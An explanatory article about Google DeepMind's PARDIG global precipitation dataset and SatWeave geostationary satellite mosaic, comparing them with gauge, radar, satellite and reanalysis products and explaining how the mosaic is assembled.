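# PARDIG and SatWeave: Google DeepMind's open datasets of global precipitation and satellite imagery

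## What did Google DeepMind release, and why is precipitation hard to map?

On 13 November 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released two open datasets about the Earth's weather, PARDIG and SatWeave. PARDIG consists of global maps of precipitation (rain, snow and other water or ice that falls from clouds). A neural network estimates the precipitation from satellite images and data on the state of the atmosphere. The name stands for Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM. GPM is the Global Precipitation Measurement mission, whose satellite supplied the measurements the network learned from. SatWeave is a mosaic of images from several geostationary weather satellites. Each satellite stays above one point on the equator and images the same part of the Earth every few minutes.

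Google DeepMind had already used both datasets in WeatherNext 3, its global weather forecasting model of September 2026. One part of the model learned to predict PARDIG's precipitation. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues describe the satellite mosaic in the model's paper, *WeatherNext 3* (2026).

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext team calls PARDIG and SatWeave "open, multi-decade foundational datasets" in its announcement, *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026). *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the precipitation maps, names Earth system science and disaster response as uses for the datasets, but it labels the estimates experimental and tells users to rely on national weather services for warnings. A Chinese news brief published the same day as the announcement, 东方财富网's *谷歌开源Weather Next3气象模型所用数据集* (2026), reports that Google DeepMind offers live data streams and archives to researchers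 and developers who model weather, water and climate.

### The datasets

PARDIG comes in two versions. PARDIG-NRT (near-real-time) covers recent years and is still growing, and each new map appears roughly 2 to 8 hours after the moment it depicts. PARDIG-LR (long record) goes further back but uses coarser inputs.

| Dataset | Period | Grid spacing | Time step | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG-NRT | 2016 to the present | 0.1° | 15 minutes | Precipitation rate |
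| PARDIG-LR | 1999 to 2023 | 0.1° | 15 minutes | Precipitation rate, from coarser inputs |
| SatWeave | 2016 to the present | 0.1° | 30 minutes to 2025, 1 hour from 2026 | Satellite images in 17 spectral channels (bands of wavelength) |

Shalev and colleagues give the 15-minute step for PARDIG in general, without specifically mentioning the long record.

"Multi-decade" describes only part of the release. PARDIG-LR covers 25 years, and the two PARDIG versions together run from 1999 to the present. SatWeave starts in 2016, so it held less than eleven years of images at release. *WeatherNext 3* gives the same starting year for the mosaic. Satellite images from before 2016 have to come from another source. PARDIG-LR uses GridSat-B1, an older archive from the US weather agency NOAA, which has three channels and one image every three hours.

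### Why precipitation is hard to observe

Temperature usually changes gradually from one town to the next, so one thermometer reading is a good estimate for a fairly large area around it. Rain is patchier, and a thunderstorm can flood one valley, leave the next one dry and end within an hour.

Shalev and colleagues measured this patchiness using radar data from 200 random hours in 2023 over the contiguous United States. The correlation in hourly precipitation between two places fell with distance, reaching about 0.1 when they were 150 to 170 km apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that precipitation at the two places rises and falls in step, and 0 would mean that there is no such relation. A station's readings can therefore represent precipitation in the surrounding area, but not much farther away.

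The difficulty also shows in how much the finished maps differ. The same team compared seven global products, including both versions of PARDIG, over 400 random hours between 2016 and 2023. The products' average rates over nearly the whole globe were similar, between 0.106 and 0.124 mm per hour, or roughly a metre of water a year. But the share of the globe with at least 0.1 mm in a given hour varied almost threefold, from 6.5% to 18.2%.

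### What each way of observing misses

**Rain gauges** collect the precipitation that falls into them. They are the only instruments discussed here that measure it directly, but most of the world has too few of them. In *Precipitation observing network gaps limit climate change impact assessment* (*Nature*, 2026), Su and colleagues found that only 13.4% of the world's land, or about 4% of the Earth's surface, meets the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for monitoring annual precipitation. Shalev and colleagues, who cite the figure, add that the gaps are severe over oceans, in developing regions and at high latitudes. Measuring an hourly cloudburst presumably takes far more stations than measuring an annual total.

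The stations that do exist crowd into the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. For their own tests, Shalev and colleagues assembled 36,678 hourly stations that passed quality checks. Only 2,841 of them, about 8%, lie between 30°S and 30°N, a belt that makes up half of the Earth's surface. (The stations come from one company's collection, which includes amateur instruments, so another archive would give a somewhat different share.)

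Interpolating between gauges does not fix this. NOAA's Climate Prediction Center produces a daily map of land precipitation from gauges alone. Its quality is poor over tropical Africa and Antarctica and varies with gauge density, according to Google Earth Engine's catalogue entry, *CPC Global Unified Gauge-Based Analysis of Daily Precipitation*. Even fewer gauges provide timely reports. The retrospective version of the map, for 1979 to 2005, uses more than 30,000 gauges, while the real-time version, for later years, uses around 17,000, according to Google Earth Engine.

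Gauges have two other limits, even where they are plentiful. Many record only daily totals, which don't show whether 40 mm fell in one hour or as steady drizzle. Each gauge also measures precipitation at a single point, so its readings are hard to compare with a map whose points are kilometres apart.

**Ground radar** covers the space between gauges. It sends out microwave pulses, and the strength of the echo from raindrops and snowflakes indicates how much precipitation is in the air. The result is a continuous map, often available within minutes at a spacing of a kilometre or two. The mapped rates are estimates, because the same echo strength can correspond to different rates depending on drop size, so the agencies that produce the best radar maps adjust them against gauges.

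Cost is the bigger obstacle. The US composite that Shalev and colleagues use as a reference merges about 180 radars, and few countries can afford a network that size. Dense, continuous coverage exists mostly in a handful of developed regions, and there is none over the open ocean. This leaves out many of the people who would gain the most from timely rain data. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) notes that vulnerable communities in the Global South frequently face intense storms that develop quickly.

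Satellites cover the rest of the world, and *A Benchmark Dataset for Satellite-Based Estimation and Detection of Rain* describes them as the only way to monitor precipitation consistently at global scale.

**Geostationary imagery** is valuable because it is frequent. The current American GOES satellites scan the full visible face of the Earth every 10 minutes, the continental United States every 5 minutes and selected small areas as often as every 30 seconds, according to *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), which presents a dataset built partly on their images. However, the images mostly show the tops of clouds. Visible light reflects off them, and the infrared channels measure their temperature, which can be used to estimate their height. Tall, cold clouds often produce heavy rain, but a high sheet of ice cloud can be just as cold and produce none, while a low, warm cloud can drizzle for hours.

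The view also gets worse farther from the equator, because the satellite images higher latitudes at a more slanted angle. NOAA's *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery*, an existing product that combines images from five satellites, covers only latitudes between 60° north and 60° south.

**Passive microwave sensors** detect the precipitation itself. The Earth's surface and atmosphere give off faint microwave radiation, which passes through most cloud. Raindrops add to this radiation and ice particles scatter it, so a sensor that records it at several frequencies picks up a signal from inside the cloud. The sensors have to fly fairly low to obtain useful detail, usually orbiting the Earth in under two hours, and at that height each one observes only a strip of ground as it passes. Hours can go by before another sensor passes over the same place.

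A continuous map requires filling in the hours between satellite overpasses. IMERG, NASA's standard satellite precipitation product, does this by "morphing", which means shifting the observed rain areas along between overpasses. Shalev and colleagues note that such gap-filling can smooth away fine structure and weaken performance on time scales shorter than a day.

**Spaceborne radar** is the most precise of the satellite methods but covers the least area. The GPM Core Observatory, operated by NASA and the Japanese space agency JAXA, carries a radar that works on the same principle as one on the ground. Each measurement, or footprint, covers a patch about 5 km across, and together the footprints form a track about 245 km wide. The satellite orbits between about 67° north and 67° south. It collects about 250,000 footprints an hour, but these cover only a few percent of the cells in a global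 grid. The track returns to any one location only once every few days, so the radar will probably miss a storm that lasts three hours. It also detects light snowfall and drizzle poorly.

The instruments that observe a place frequently do not measure precipitation well, while more accurate ones are seldom in the right place. PARDIG is an attempt to get around this by using the GPM radar's passes to learn what precipitation looks like in the data that are always available.

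### Grid spacing, rates and reanalysis

Precipitation maps are grids, with spacing usually stated in degrees of latitude and longitude. One tenth of a degree is about 11.1 km at the equator. The north–south distance stays nearly constant across the globe, but the east–west distance shrinks to about 5.6 km at 60° latitude because the meridians converge towards the poles. A global grid at 0.1° has about 6.5 million points. PARDIG-NRT has one map every 15 minutes, which adds up to 96 maps and more than 600 million values a day.

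A pattern has to span at least two grid steps to show up in a dataset, which at 0.1° means about 22 km. A dataset can also have less detail than its grid spacing allows. PARDIG-LR and PARDIG-NRT have the same 0.1° spacing in the table above, but all of PARDIG-LR's inputs are at 0.25° (about 28 km) or coarser, and Shalev and colleagues find that its variation falls off more steeply than PARDIG-NRT's at scales below about 100 km.

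A precipitation *rate* is the intensity at one moment, in millimetres per hour. An *accumulation* is the depth of water that falls over a period, in millimetres, and one millimetre equals one litre on every square metre. Each PARDIG map gives a rate. To obtain the accumulation over an hour that ends at time *t*, Shalev and colleagues average the four most recent maps:

$$R_{1h}(t) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\,r(t-45\,\text{min}) + r(t-30\,\text{min}) + r(t-15\,\text{min}) + r(t)\,\right]$$

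Here *r* is the rate on each map. Because the average covers exactly one hour, its value in millimetres per hour equals the depth in millimetres. If the four maps show 0, 24, 4 and 0 mm/h as a shower passes, the accumulation is 7 mm. The same shower can therefore be reported as a peak of 24 mm/h or as 7 mm in the hour.

How heavy a given rain rate is depends on how long it lasts. An average of 25 mm/h produces 25 mm of water over one hour but 150 mm over six, which is much rarer. Shalev and colleagues therefore warn against comparing accuracy scores between storms that they assessed over windows of different lengths.

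The R in PARDIG stands for *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather. A weather centre runs a physical model of the atmosphere forward by a few hours, compares the result with observations from that time, adjusts the result towards them and runs the model forward again from there. Repeating this over decades gives a complete record, even for places where nobody was measuring. The most widely used reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European weather centre ECMWF and goes back to 1940.

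Observations of temperature, wind and humidity keep such a model close to what really happened, but its precipitation is mostly not corrected against observations. The model generates precipitation from a simplified description of clouds, and the errors are systematic: light rain falls too often, heavy rain is too weak, and storms that build up with the heat of the day start too early.

PARDIG's network estimates precipitation from satellite images and from fields such as temperature, wind and humidity, which come from ECMWF's models. It does this using the relationship it has learned between these inputs and the GPM measurements. PARDIG is a reanalysis only in a loose sense, because its network doesn't fit a physical model to observations.

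## What global precipitation maps existed before?

Before PARDIG, hydrologists and forecasters could choose among well over a dozen global or near-global precipitation maps. All of them draw on gauges, satellites, weather models or some mixture of these, and much of their error comes from how they estimate precipitation where and when nobody measured it.

Wang, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *MSWEP V3*, compared 19 such maps with daily readings from up to 15,958 gauges. They were testing a map of their own and had kept these gauges out of its training. Their main score is the Kling-Gupta Efficiency (KGE), which combines three kinds of error:

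$$\mathrm{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2 + (\gamma-1)^2}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between mapped and measured daily precipitation, *β* is the ratio of their averages, and *γ* is the ratio of their relative variability (standard deviation divided by mean). A perfect map scores 1. Rain on the wrong days lowers the score through *r*, and too little contrast between wet and dry days lowers it through *γ*.

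| Map | Built from | Grid, time step | Delay | KGE | Error in peak amounts | Error in wet days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC Unified | Gauges | 0.5°, daily | 1 day | 0.54 | −18% | +3 |
| IMERG Early | Satellites | 0.1°, 30 min | 4 hours | 0.47 | −6% | +3 |
| IMERG Final | Satellites, gauges | 0.1°, 30 min | 3.5 months | 0.62 | +3% | +3 |
| ERA5 | Weather model | 0.25°, hourly | 5 days (preliminary) | 0.61 | −17% | +26 |
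| MSWEP V3, before gauge correction | Satellites, weather model | 0.1°, hourly | 5 days (first estimate: 2 hours) | 0.69 | +2% | −7 |

The scores and errors are medians over the gauges. Only about 12% of the gauges are in tropical climates, so the medians mostly describe the temperate and cold parts of the world.

### Gauge-only grids

The German weather service's Global Precipitation Climatology Centre (GPCC) has the most comprehensive collection of monthly gauge data. Its main grid covers land from 1891 to 2020 at 0.25° and uses about 86,000 gauges. CPC Unified, the daily gauge map from NOAA's Climate Prediction Center, is coarser but up to date.

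Both fill a cell that has no gauge with a weighted average of the stations around it. If four equally distant gauges report 40, 0, 0 and 0 mm, equal weights give the cell between them 10 mm, whether or not the storm reached it. Interpolation therefore lowers peaks and spreads rain over too large an area, and it misses a storm that passes between all four gauges. Interpolation probably accounts for much of the 18% shortfall in CPC Unified's peaks, although averaging over its 55 km cells would lower some local peaks even without it.

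How much this matters depends on the distance to the next gauge. Wang and colleagues put the median distance at 79 km over land outside Antarctica, and only 21% of that land has a daily gauge within 25 km. (They relied mainly on global archives, so some countries may have more gauges than they could count.)

The gauges also have errors. Wind can carry precipitation past the opening, and in extreme cases a gauge misses up to 90% of it. Mountain gauges tend to stand at low elevations, although more precipitation usually falls higher up.

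Studies that compare satellite maps with daily gauges make the maps look worse than they are if they ignore when the gauges were read. Observers often read daily gauges in the morning, so a total dated Tuesday can consist largely of Monday's rain. When Wang and colleagues matched a version of IMERG to each station's reporting time, its average correlation with the gauges rose from 0.41 to 0.52.

### IMERG and the gaps between satellites

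NASA builds IMERG mainly from the passive microwave sensors of many satellites. The GPROF algorithm turns each sensor's readings into precipitation rates. NASA then calibrates these rates to CORRA, the GPM product that combines radar and microwave readings, so that estimates from different sensors are consistent. IMERG maps precipitation on a 0.1° grid every half hour, as NASA's *IMERG V07 Technical Documentation* describes.

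The microwave rates are weaker over land. Raindrops stand out against the ocean, which emits little microwave radiation, but land emits so much that it hides them. Over land, the algorithm therefore relies mostly on radiation scattered by ice particles and large drops, which is a weaker clue to rain at the ground, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Satellite-Based Estimation and Detection of Rain*. Ice also forms aloft before rain reaches the surface, which is one reason IMERG's rain begins too early, by 26 minutes on average in a study that Wang and colleagues cite.

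In any half hour, much of the grid has no microwave pass, and in the tropics the gap between passes can exceed three hours. NASA fills these gaps by morphing, which carries the rain areas from the last pass forward along the estimated motion of the weather, carries those from the next pass backward, and averages the two. Up to version 5, NASA estimated the motion from cloud tops in infrared images. Version 6 instead uses the large-scale motion of selected atmospheric variables, according to the paper *IMERG V06*.

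In its simplest form, the average at time *t* between passes at *t*₁ and *t*₂ is

$$\hat r(t) = \frac{t_2 - t}{t_2 - t_1}\, r_1 + \frac{t - t_1}{t_2 - t_1}\, r_2$$

where *r*₁ is the rate carried forward and *r*₂ the rate carried backward.

For example, a storm might stay in one place and drop 20 mm/h for exactly one hour, with a satellite pass every three hours. If the 15:00 pass detects the storm and the 12:00 and 18:00 passes detect no rain, the formula produces rain that builds from 12:00, peaks at 20 mm/h at 15:00 and fades out by 18:00. That adds up to 60 mm over six hours, when 20 mm fell in one. If the storm starts and ends between two passes, the formula produces no rain. On average, one such storm in three is detected, so the long-run average is correct (a third of 60 is 20), but the map is wrong for every storm of this kind.

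The maps misrepresent longer storms too. If the forward and backward estimates put the same 20 mm/h cell in two different places, their average halfway between passes contains two cells of 10 mm/h, which halves the peak rain rate and doubles the wet area.

IMERG's real weights come from a Kalman filter, which weights each estimate by its expected error, so the actual numbers differ from these. But NASA's *IMERG V07 Release Notes* (2023) state that averaging in the filter does distort the distribution of rates. In response, version 7 introduced a correction called SHARPEN, which can restore heavy rates but can't recover a storm that no sensor observed. Version 7 also removed leftover limits that had capped rates at 50 mm/h in the infrared part of the system and 120 mm/h in the microwave part.

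Infrared images from geostationary satellites help with those storms. An algorithm (PDIR) estimates rain from the temperature of cloud tops, NASA recalibrates the estimates, and the filter blends them in to help fill the gaps. Like other infrared methods, PDIR can mistake cold cloud for rain. PDIR-Now, the real-time product from the same algorithm, had a median daily correlation of 0.39 with the gauges used by Wang and colleagues, compared with 0.67 for the IMERG version that appears after half a day.

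Only the final version uses gauge data, which come from GPCC. NASA scales the half-hourly values so that they sum to a monthly combination of satellite and gauge data. NASA's *GPM Level 3 IMERG Monthly 0.1 x 0.1 degree V03* describes this step for an early release. If the satellites give 80 mm for a month and the combination gives 100 mm, NASA raises every half-hourly value by a quarter. If the missing 20 mm fell in one storm between satellite passes, the adjustment adds it to the month's other storms.

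Wang and colleagues found that the median monthly correlation rises from 0.71 in the half-day version to 0.88 in the final one, but the daily correlation rises only from 0.67 to 0.71.

NASA runs the whole calculation three times. IMERG Early comes out after about 4 hours and can only project rain forward in time from the last satellite pass, because the next pass has not happened yet. IMERG Late follows after 12 to 14 hours and IMERG Final after about 3.5 months.

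#### The move to version 8

That last delay is currently longer because IMERG is between versions. The final record of version 7 stops in September 2025 because NASA is upgrading the CORRA and GPROF data used to produce it. NASA's *PMM, PPS, GES DISC Release GPM Data Processed Under Algorithm 08* (2026) announced in April that GPROF now uses a convolutional neural network, which outputs probabilities, instead of its older statistical method.

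The Early and Late runs have continued in a hybrid mode, with version 7 code and version 8 microwave rates, which could cause breaks in their records, according to NASA's *IMERG V08 Transition Schedule* (2026). In June, *Upgrades and Early Results for IMERG V08* (Huffman, Tan and colleagues, 2026) still listed a summer release for version 8. By August the team was waiting for one of the input products, and NASA's *Update to the IMERG V08 Transition Schedule, Aug. 2026* (2026) moved the Final run to autumn and the Early and Late runs to winter at the earliest. Shalev and colleagues describe version 8 as still in development, and their comparisons with IMERG all use version 7.

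### ERA5 and HRES

ERA5 and HRES, both from ECMWF, have no gaps between satellite passes because a model calculates the weather everywhere at every step. HRES is the operational forecast, and its map of past rain consists of the first six hours of each forecast. HRES has a finer grid than ERA5 (0.1° against 0.25°) and newer physics, but fewer observations arrive in time to correct it.

Those observations do little to correct the model's rainfall, because many different states of the atmosphere can produce the same rain, and a rainfall reading of zero doesn't show how close the air was to raining. So the model has to generate rain from its own physics.

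The rising air in a thunderstorm is typically a few kilometres across, but an ERA5 grid cell is about 28 km wide, so the model cannot simulate individual updraughts. Instead, it uses a simplified formula, called a parameterisation, which takes the cell's average temperature and humidity and estimates how much air rises and how much precipitation falls.

Such a formula tends to switch on as soon as average conditions become slightly favourable, releasing a little rain over the whole cell. In the real atmosphere, energy often builds up for hours before a single storm releases it. The model's frequent drizzle uses up that energy early and leaves less for heavy rain. The timing error has a similar cause. The formula responds quickly when the sun warms the ground, so modelled storms tend to peak around midday or in the early afternoon, while real clouds need hours to grow deep and often rain hardest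 in the late afternoon or evening.

The size of ERA5's grid cells also limits how well it can represent heavy rain. A storm that covers 25 km² and drops 50 mm/h averages only 1.6 mm/h over an ERA5 cell. Even a perfect model would give that value on the same grid, so errors in the physics don't explain all of ERA5's missing heavy rain.

The gauge comparison fits this account. At the median gauge, ERA5 has 26 too many wet days per year and its peaks are 17% too low. The Japanese reanalysis JRA-3Q errs in the same directions, with 16 extra wet days and peaks 16% too low, as does the American analysis GDAS, with 18 extra wet days and peaks 9% too low. The errors are also consistent from place to place. ERA5's median wet-day error is 26 days with or without its sign, so it must be positive nearly everywhere. IMERG Final's errors are about as large (28 days without the sign), but they go in both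 directions and mostly cancel, leaving the +3 in the table.

Even so, ERA5 is more accurate than IMERG Late where large weather fronts bring most of the rain, because a front spans many grid cells. In cold climates, ERA5's median KGE is 0.68, compared with 0.43 for IMERG Late. In the tropics, where thunderstorms dominate, IMERG Late's median is higher, at 0.36 to ERA5's 0.26.

### Merged products

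Researchers merge these sources because their strengths are opposite. MSWEP V3, a map built by Wang and colleagues, starts from finished precipitation estimates, mainly ERA5, IMERG and IMERG's Japanese counterpart GSMaP. The team used data from 15,959 gauges to train models made of many decision trees, which combine these estimates based on each place's latitude, longitude, terrain and climate.

The new version of MSWEP uses four models in sequence. The first estimates the daily total, and the second divides it into three-hour amounts. The third restores the contrast between light and heavy rain, which averaging and machine learning both tend to flatten, and the fourth divides the result into hourly amounts. The previous version, which used a simpler weighted average, had 24 too many wet days and peaks that were 21% too low. The new version has 7 too few wet days and peaks that are 2% too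 high.

Up to four daily gauges within 500 km then correct each cell's estimate, with closer gauges counting more, and GPCC's monthly data correct the longer-term totals. To measure the benefit of the daily step, Wang and colleagues left out each of 57,666 gauges in turn and predicted its readings from its neighbours. The median daily correlation rose by 0.09 from 0.67. The gain was greatest in the tropics close to other gauges, and negligible at many stations without enough neighbours.

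MSWEP's first estimate for a new hour is available after two hours, but it is much less accurate than the headline score indicates. It uses only PDIR-Now, and the model behind it has a median KGE of 0.33. Better inputs arrive after three to four hours and raise the score to as much as 0.77. Full consistency with the historical record takes about five days, when ERA5 becomes available.

A merged map also inherits the faults of its inputs. If a storm is missing from both IMERG and ERA5, the decision trees have little information from which to recover it, and Shalev and colleagues give this as a reason to learn directly from the satellite images. Over the oceans and at high latitudes, the trees extrapolate from relationships on land, which Wang and colleagues warn can create false patterns. They also attribute an apparent drying of Central Africa in MSWEP to changes in the observations used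 in ERA5. They tested MSWEP on a random half of their gauges, so many of the test gauges are probably near gauges used in training. MSWEP's lead may be smaller in regions with no gauges.

CHIRPS, another merged product, was built to track rainfall over seasons and is a poor guide to a single storm. *New Rainfall Dataset Enhances Global Weather Monitoring* (Tasoff, June 2026) describes a dataset from the University of California, Santa Barbara, that is probably CHIRPS3. The university's Climate Hazards Center released CHIRPS3 in 2025, described it in a recent journal article, and uses it to monitor drought and food security. Its predecessor, CHIRPS2, combines satellite, model and gauge data into daily maps of land between 50°N and 50°S. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, CHIRPS2 had a monthly correlation of 0.85 but a daily one of only 0.46.

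### Maps from neural networks

Google had trained neural networks on GPM's radar measurements before PARDIG. For *Oya*, Brempong, Hassen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate precipitation from geostationary images alone, using all available visible and infrared channels. The training target was CORRA, GPM's radar-based precipitation estimates. According to Google's catalogue entry, the dataset has one map every 30 minutes on a 5 km grid, covers 60°N to 60°S and goes back to 2004.

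Dry points outnumber wet ones by about 18 to 1 in the CORRA data, so a single network could score well in training by predicting almost no rain. Brempong and colleagues split the task between two networks. One predicts whether it is raining, and the other, trained only on rainy points, estimates the rate. The final value is the product of their outputs. Both are U-Nets, a type of image network that combines broad context with fine detail. Because CORRA's narrow tracks provide little data, the researchers trained the networks first on IMERG Final, which covers the whole globe, and then on CORRA.

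The tests used CORRA measurements from 2022, a year outside the training data. The score was the Critical Success Index (CSI), which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. At a threshold of 0.2 mm/h over Africa, Oya scored 0.52, IMERG Early 0.45 and IMERG Final 0.41, although IMERG Final was better at high intensities. Using CORRA as the reference favours Oya, which was trained on data from the same instrument. But the test hours all coincide with a GPM pass, when IMERG has fresh microwave data and doesn't need morphing, so Oya's advantage may well be larger in the hours between passes.

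PDIR-Now's result in the same comparison also looks doubtful. It scored only 0.03 over Africa and detected 7.5% of the wet points, although it marked points as wet almost twice as often as CORRA did. Marking the same number of points at random would have detected roughly 10%. PDIR-Now correlates modestly with daily gauges, so its low score seems more likely to come from a mismatch of time or position in the comparison than from a complete lack of skill.

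In tests of Oya's design over Africa, a network that used a single infrared channel scored 0.32, and one that used all channels scored 0.49. Training the all-channel network on IMERG first raised its score to 0.52. Larger image patches also helped, up to about 320 km across. Oya gets worse towards the poles, where the satellites view clouds at a slant and tall clouds appear displaced, and it performs poorly over the Tibetan Plateau. Supplying the viewing angles and cloud heights did not help.

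Other teams train networks on ground radar, which few regions have. SatRain, a benchmark dataset from the International Precipitation Working Group, pairs microwave and geostationary observations with US radar for training. It has separate test data from the United States, South Korea and a dense gauge network in Austria. Networks trained on the US data had notable biases in South Korea and Austria, probably because the relationship between clouds and rain is different there.

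SatRain was created because each team used its own region, period and sensors, which made published results hard to compare. Its creators trained three networks of the same design on different inputs. The network given microwave data did best, generally followed by the one given many geostationary channels and then the one given a single infrared channel. The microwave network also beat version 7 of GPROF, IMERG's older microwave algorithm, with the same observations, so GPROF was not using all the information in them.

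The benchmark's snowfall data are highly uncertain. Because every sample coincides with a microwave pass, the benchmark can rank methods for turning an observation into a rain rate, but it cannot measure how well a global map fills the hours between passes.

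## How is SatWeave assembled from separate satellites?

Geostationary satellites avoid the hours-long gaps that microwave sensors leave, but each one covers only part of the globe. From about 35,800 km above the equator, a satellite can see out to about 81° from the point directly below it. That is at most 42% of the Earth's surface, much of it viewed at a slant, so a global map needs several satellites.

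Agrawal and colleagues describe the method in the most detail. They built the mosaic for Global MetNet, a model that forecasts precipitation up to 12 hours ahead, and Shalev and colleagues identify SatWeave as that mosaic. Some details may have changed between the 2025 paper and the public release. For example, Agrawal and colleagues include a South Korean satellite, while Shalev and colleagues mention only the American, European and Japanese series (GOES, Meteosat and Himawari).

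### The satellites

| Satellite | Operator | Main region |
|---|---|---|
| GOES-18 | NOAA (United States) | Western Americas, Pacific |
| GOES-19 | NOAA (United States) | Eastern Americas, Atlantic |
| Meteosat-11, Meteosat-12 | EUMETSAT (Europe) | Europe, North Africa |
| Meteosat-9 | EUMETSAT (Europe) | Indian Ocean |
| Himawari-9 | Japan Meteorological Agency | East Asia, western Pacific |
| GK-2A | Korea Meteorological Administration | East Asia, western Pacific |

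The satellites' views extend well beyond these regions and overlap. AWS's *NOAA Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery (GMGSI)*, an entry in Amazon's catalogue of open data, lists the eastern GOES position as 75° west and the western one as 137.2° west. The two satellites are only 62° apart, so both view most of North America.

These satellites haven't been in service for the whole record. For earlier dates, Agrawal and colleagues used equivalent older satellites where they could.

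### Building one frame

SatWeave's assembly starts with level 1b data, in which the agencies have already converted each instrument's raw signal into physical units. The visible and near-infrared channels give reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that clouds or the ground send back. The other infrared channels give brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the measured radiation.

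Each satellite's image shows the Earth as a disc centred on a different point on the equator. Agrawal and colleagues use satpy, an open-source Python library, to read the agencies' files and reproject the discs onto a common map.

SatWeave has one frame every 30 minutes because its satellites scan at different intervals. GOES scans its full disc every 10 minutes and the second-generation Meteosats (Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11) every 15, so the two schedules coincide every 30 minutes.

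#### Matching the channels

The instruments do not all measure the same wavelengths, so Agrawal and colleagues had to decide which bands belong together. They sorted the bands of all satellites from narrowest to widest and went through them in that order. If a band overlapped none of those already chosen, it became a new output channel. They then assigned each satellite's bands to the overlapping channels with the nearest centres.

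Starting with the narrow bands keeps distinct channels separate. The second-generation Meteosats have one wide band from about 9.8 to 11.8 micrometres (µm), while newer instruments such as Himawari's have two narrower bands near 10.4 and 11.2 µm. Because the narrow bands come first, both become channels, and the wide band, centred about halfway between them, goes into the 11.2 µm channel. If the wide band had come first, it would have prevented both narrow bands from becoming channels.

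As a result, one channel can combine measurements from slightly different ranges of wavelengths. At 11.2 µm, data for the Indian Ocean come mainly from Meteosat-9's wide band and data for the Americas from a narrower GOES band, so identical clouds in the two regions could have slightly different brightness temperatures. Agrawal and colleagues don't describe any step that adjusts one satellite's readings to match another's.

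The procedure produced 18 channels, but Global MetNet used 17, and the public dataset also has 17. Neither paper names the missing channel, but it may be the one at 0.91 µm, which only Meteosat-12 supplies.

#### Blending the overlaps

Taking each point from the nearest satellite would leave a visible line wherever one satellite's territory ends. Agrawal and colleagues instead average the satellites' values, giving more weight to a satellite near the centre of its view. The weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. A standard form of such an average is

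$$v = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-d_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where *v*ᵢ is the value from satellite *i*, *d*ᵢ is the distance from the centre of its view, and *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls. The paper doesn't give the width of the curve. With *σ* at 30°, a point 20° from one satellite's centre and 40° from another's would get about two thirds of its value from the nearer satellite. If the nearer one measured 220 K and the other 226 K, the blended value would be 222 K. Towards the edge of a satellite's view its weight becomes very small, so the map has no sudden jump there.

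Agrawal and colleagues blend each channel at the finest resolution any contributing satellite offers, but no finer than 1 km. They then resample the result to the grid their model uses, which was 0.05° for Global MetNet. The public SatWeave grid is 0.1°, so each of its cells covers four Global MetNet cells.

Small storms lose detail at 0.1° spacing. A 0.1° cell at the equator covers about 123 km². Suppose one contains a 25 km² storm top at 215 K, surrounded by sea at 293 K. If the resampling averages the pixels, the cell's value is about 277 K, which a full layer of low cloud could also produce.

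The agencies deliver their data with a delay of about half an hour, and processing takes slightly less than another half hour. A real-time frame is therefore ready about an hour after the moment it shows.

### What the channels show

The table groups the 18 channels by the kind of radiation they record. PARDIG-NRT uses 11 of them.

| Group | Wavelengths (µm) | What they show | Used by PARDIG-NRT |
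|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.47, 0.51, 0.64 | Reflected sunlight; thick cloud is bright | 0.64 |
| Near-infrared | 0.86, 0.91, 1.37, 1.61, 2.25 | Reflected sunlight; vegetation, thin high cloud, snow and ice, size of cloud particles | 0.86, 1.61 |
| Shortwave infrared | 3.83 | Heat at night, heat and sunlight by day; fog, low cloud, fires | 3.83 |
| Water vapour | 6.20, 6.94, 7.33 | Moisture, from the upper troposphere (6.20) to lower levels (7.33) | 6.20, 7.33 |
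| Thermal infrared | 8.59, 9.62, 10.4, 11.2, 12.4, 13.3 | Mostly the temperature of cloud tops or of the ground under clear sky | All except 10.4 |

The names of the GOES bands reflect some of these uses. NOAA's *GOES-East* image viewer labels the near-infrared bands "Veggie", cirrus, snow/ice and cloud particle.

Several channels are useful because different clouds can look alike in one of them. For example, a low cloud and a thunderstorm can look equally white in visible light. If the sea below is at 20 °C and the air cools by 6.5 °C per kilometre, the top of a low cloud at 1 km is at about 287 K, and the top of a thunderstorm at 12 km is at about 215 K. The 11.2 µm channel easily distinguishes the two. The 6.20 µm channel also helps, because moisture above the low cloud largely hides it by absorbing most of its radiation, while the thunderstorm rises above most of the moisture and stands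 out.

Temperature alone can't distinguish a thunderstorm from a high sheet of ice cloud. During the day, the visible channels help because thin ice cloud reflects less sunlight than a deep storm. At night, the difference between the 11.2 and 12.4 µm readings gives a weaker clue, because thin ice cloud absorbs the two wavelengths differently.

When Agrawal and colleagues trained Global MetNet without satellite images, its CSI for current precipitation fell by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 worldwide, more than when they removed any other input. The model still had ECMWF's weather fields, so the drop measures only what the images added to those fields.

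### The public dataset and Google's own versions

At the half-hourly rate of 2016 to 2025, one day of the public SatWeave contains

$$3{,}600 \times 1{,}800 \times 17 \times 48 \approx 5.3 \text{ billion values,}$$

or 8.5 times as many as a day of PARDIG-NRT. At two bytes per value, that is about 10.6 GB a day before compression, or nearly 4 TB a year. The hourly frames from 2026 onward halve these amounts.

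Google's models use other versions of the mosaic, and NOAA has two comparable products of its own.

| Images | Channels | Grid | Time step | Start of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public SatWeave | 17 | 0.1° | 30 minutes, 1 hour from 2026 | 2016 |
| Input to PARDIG-NRT | 11 | 0.1° and 0.25° | 30 minutes | 2016 |
| Input to WeatherNext 3 | 11 | 0.1° | 1 hour | 2016 |
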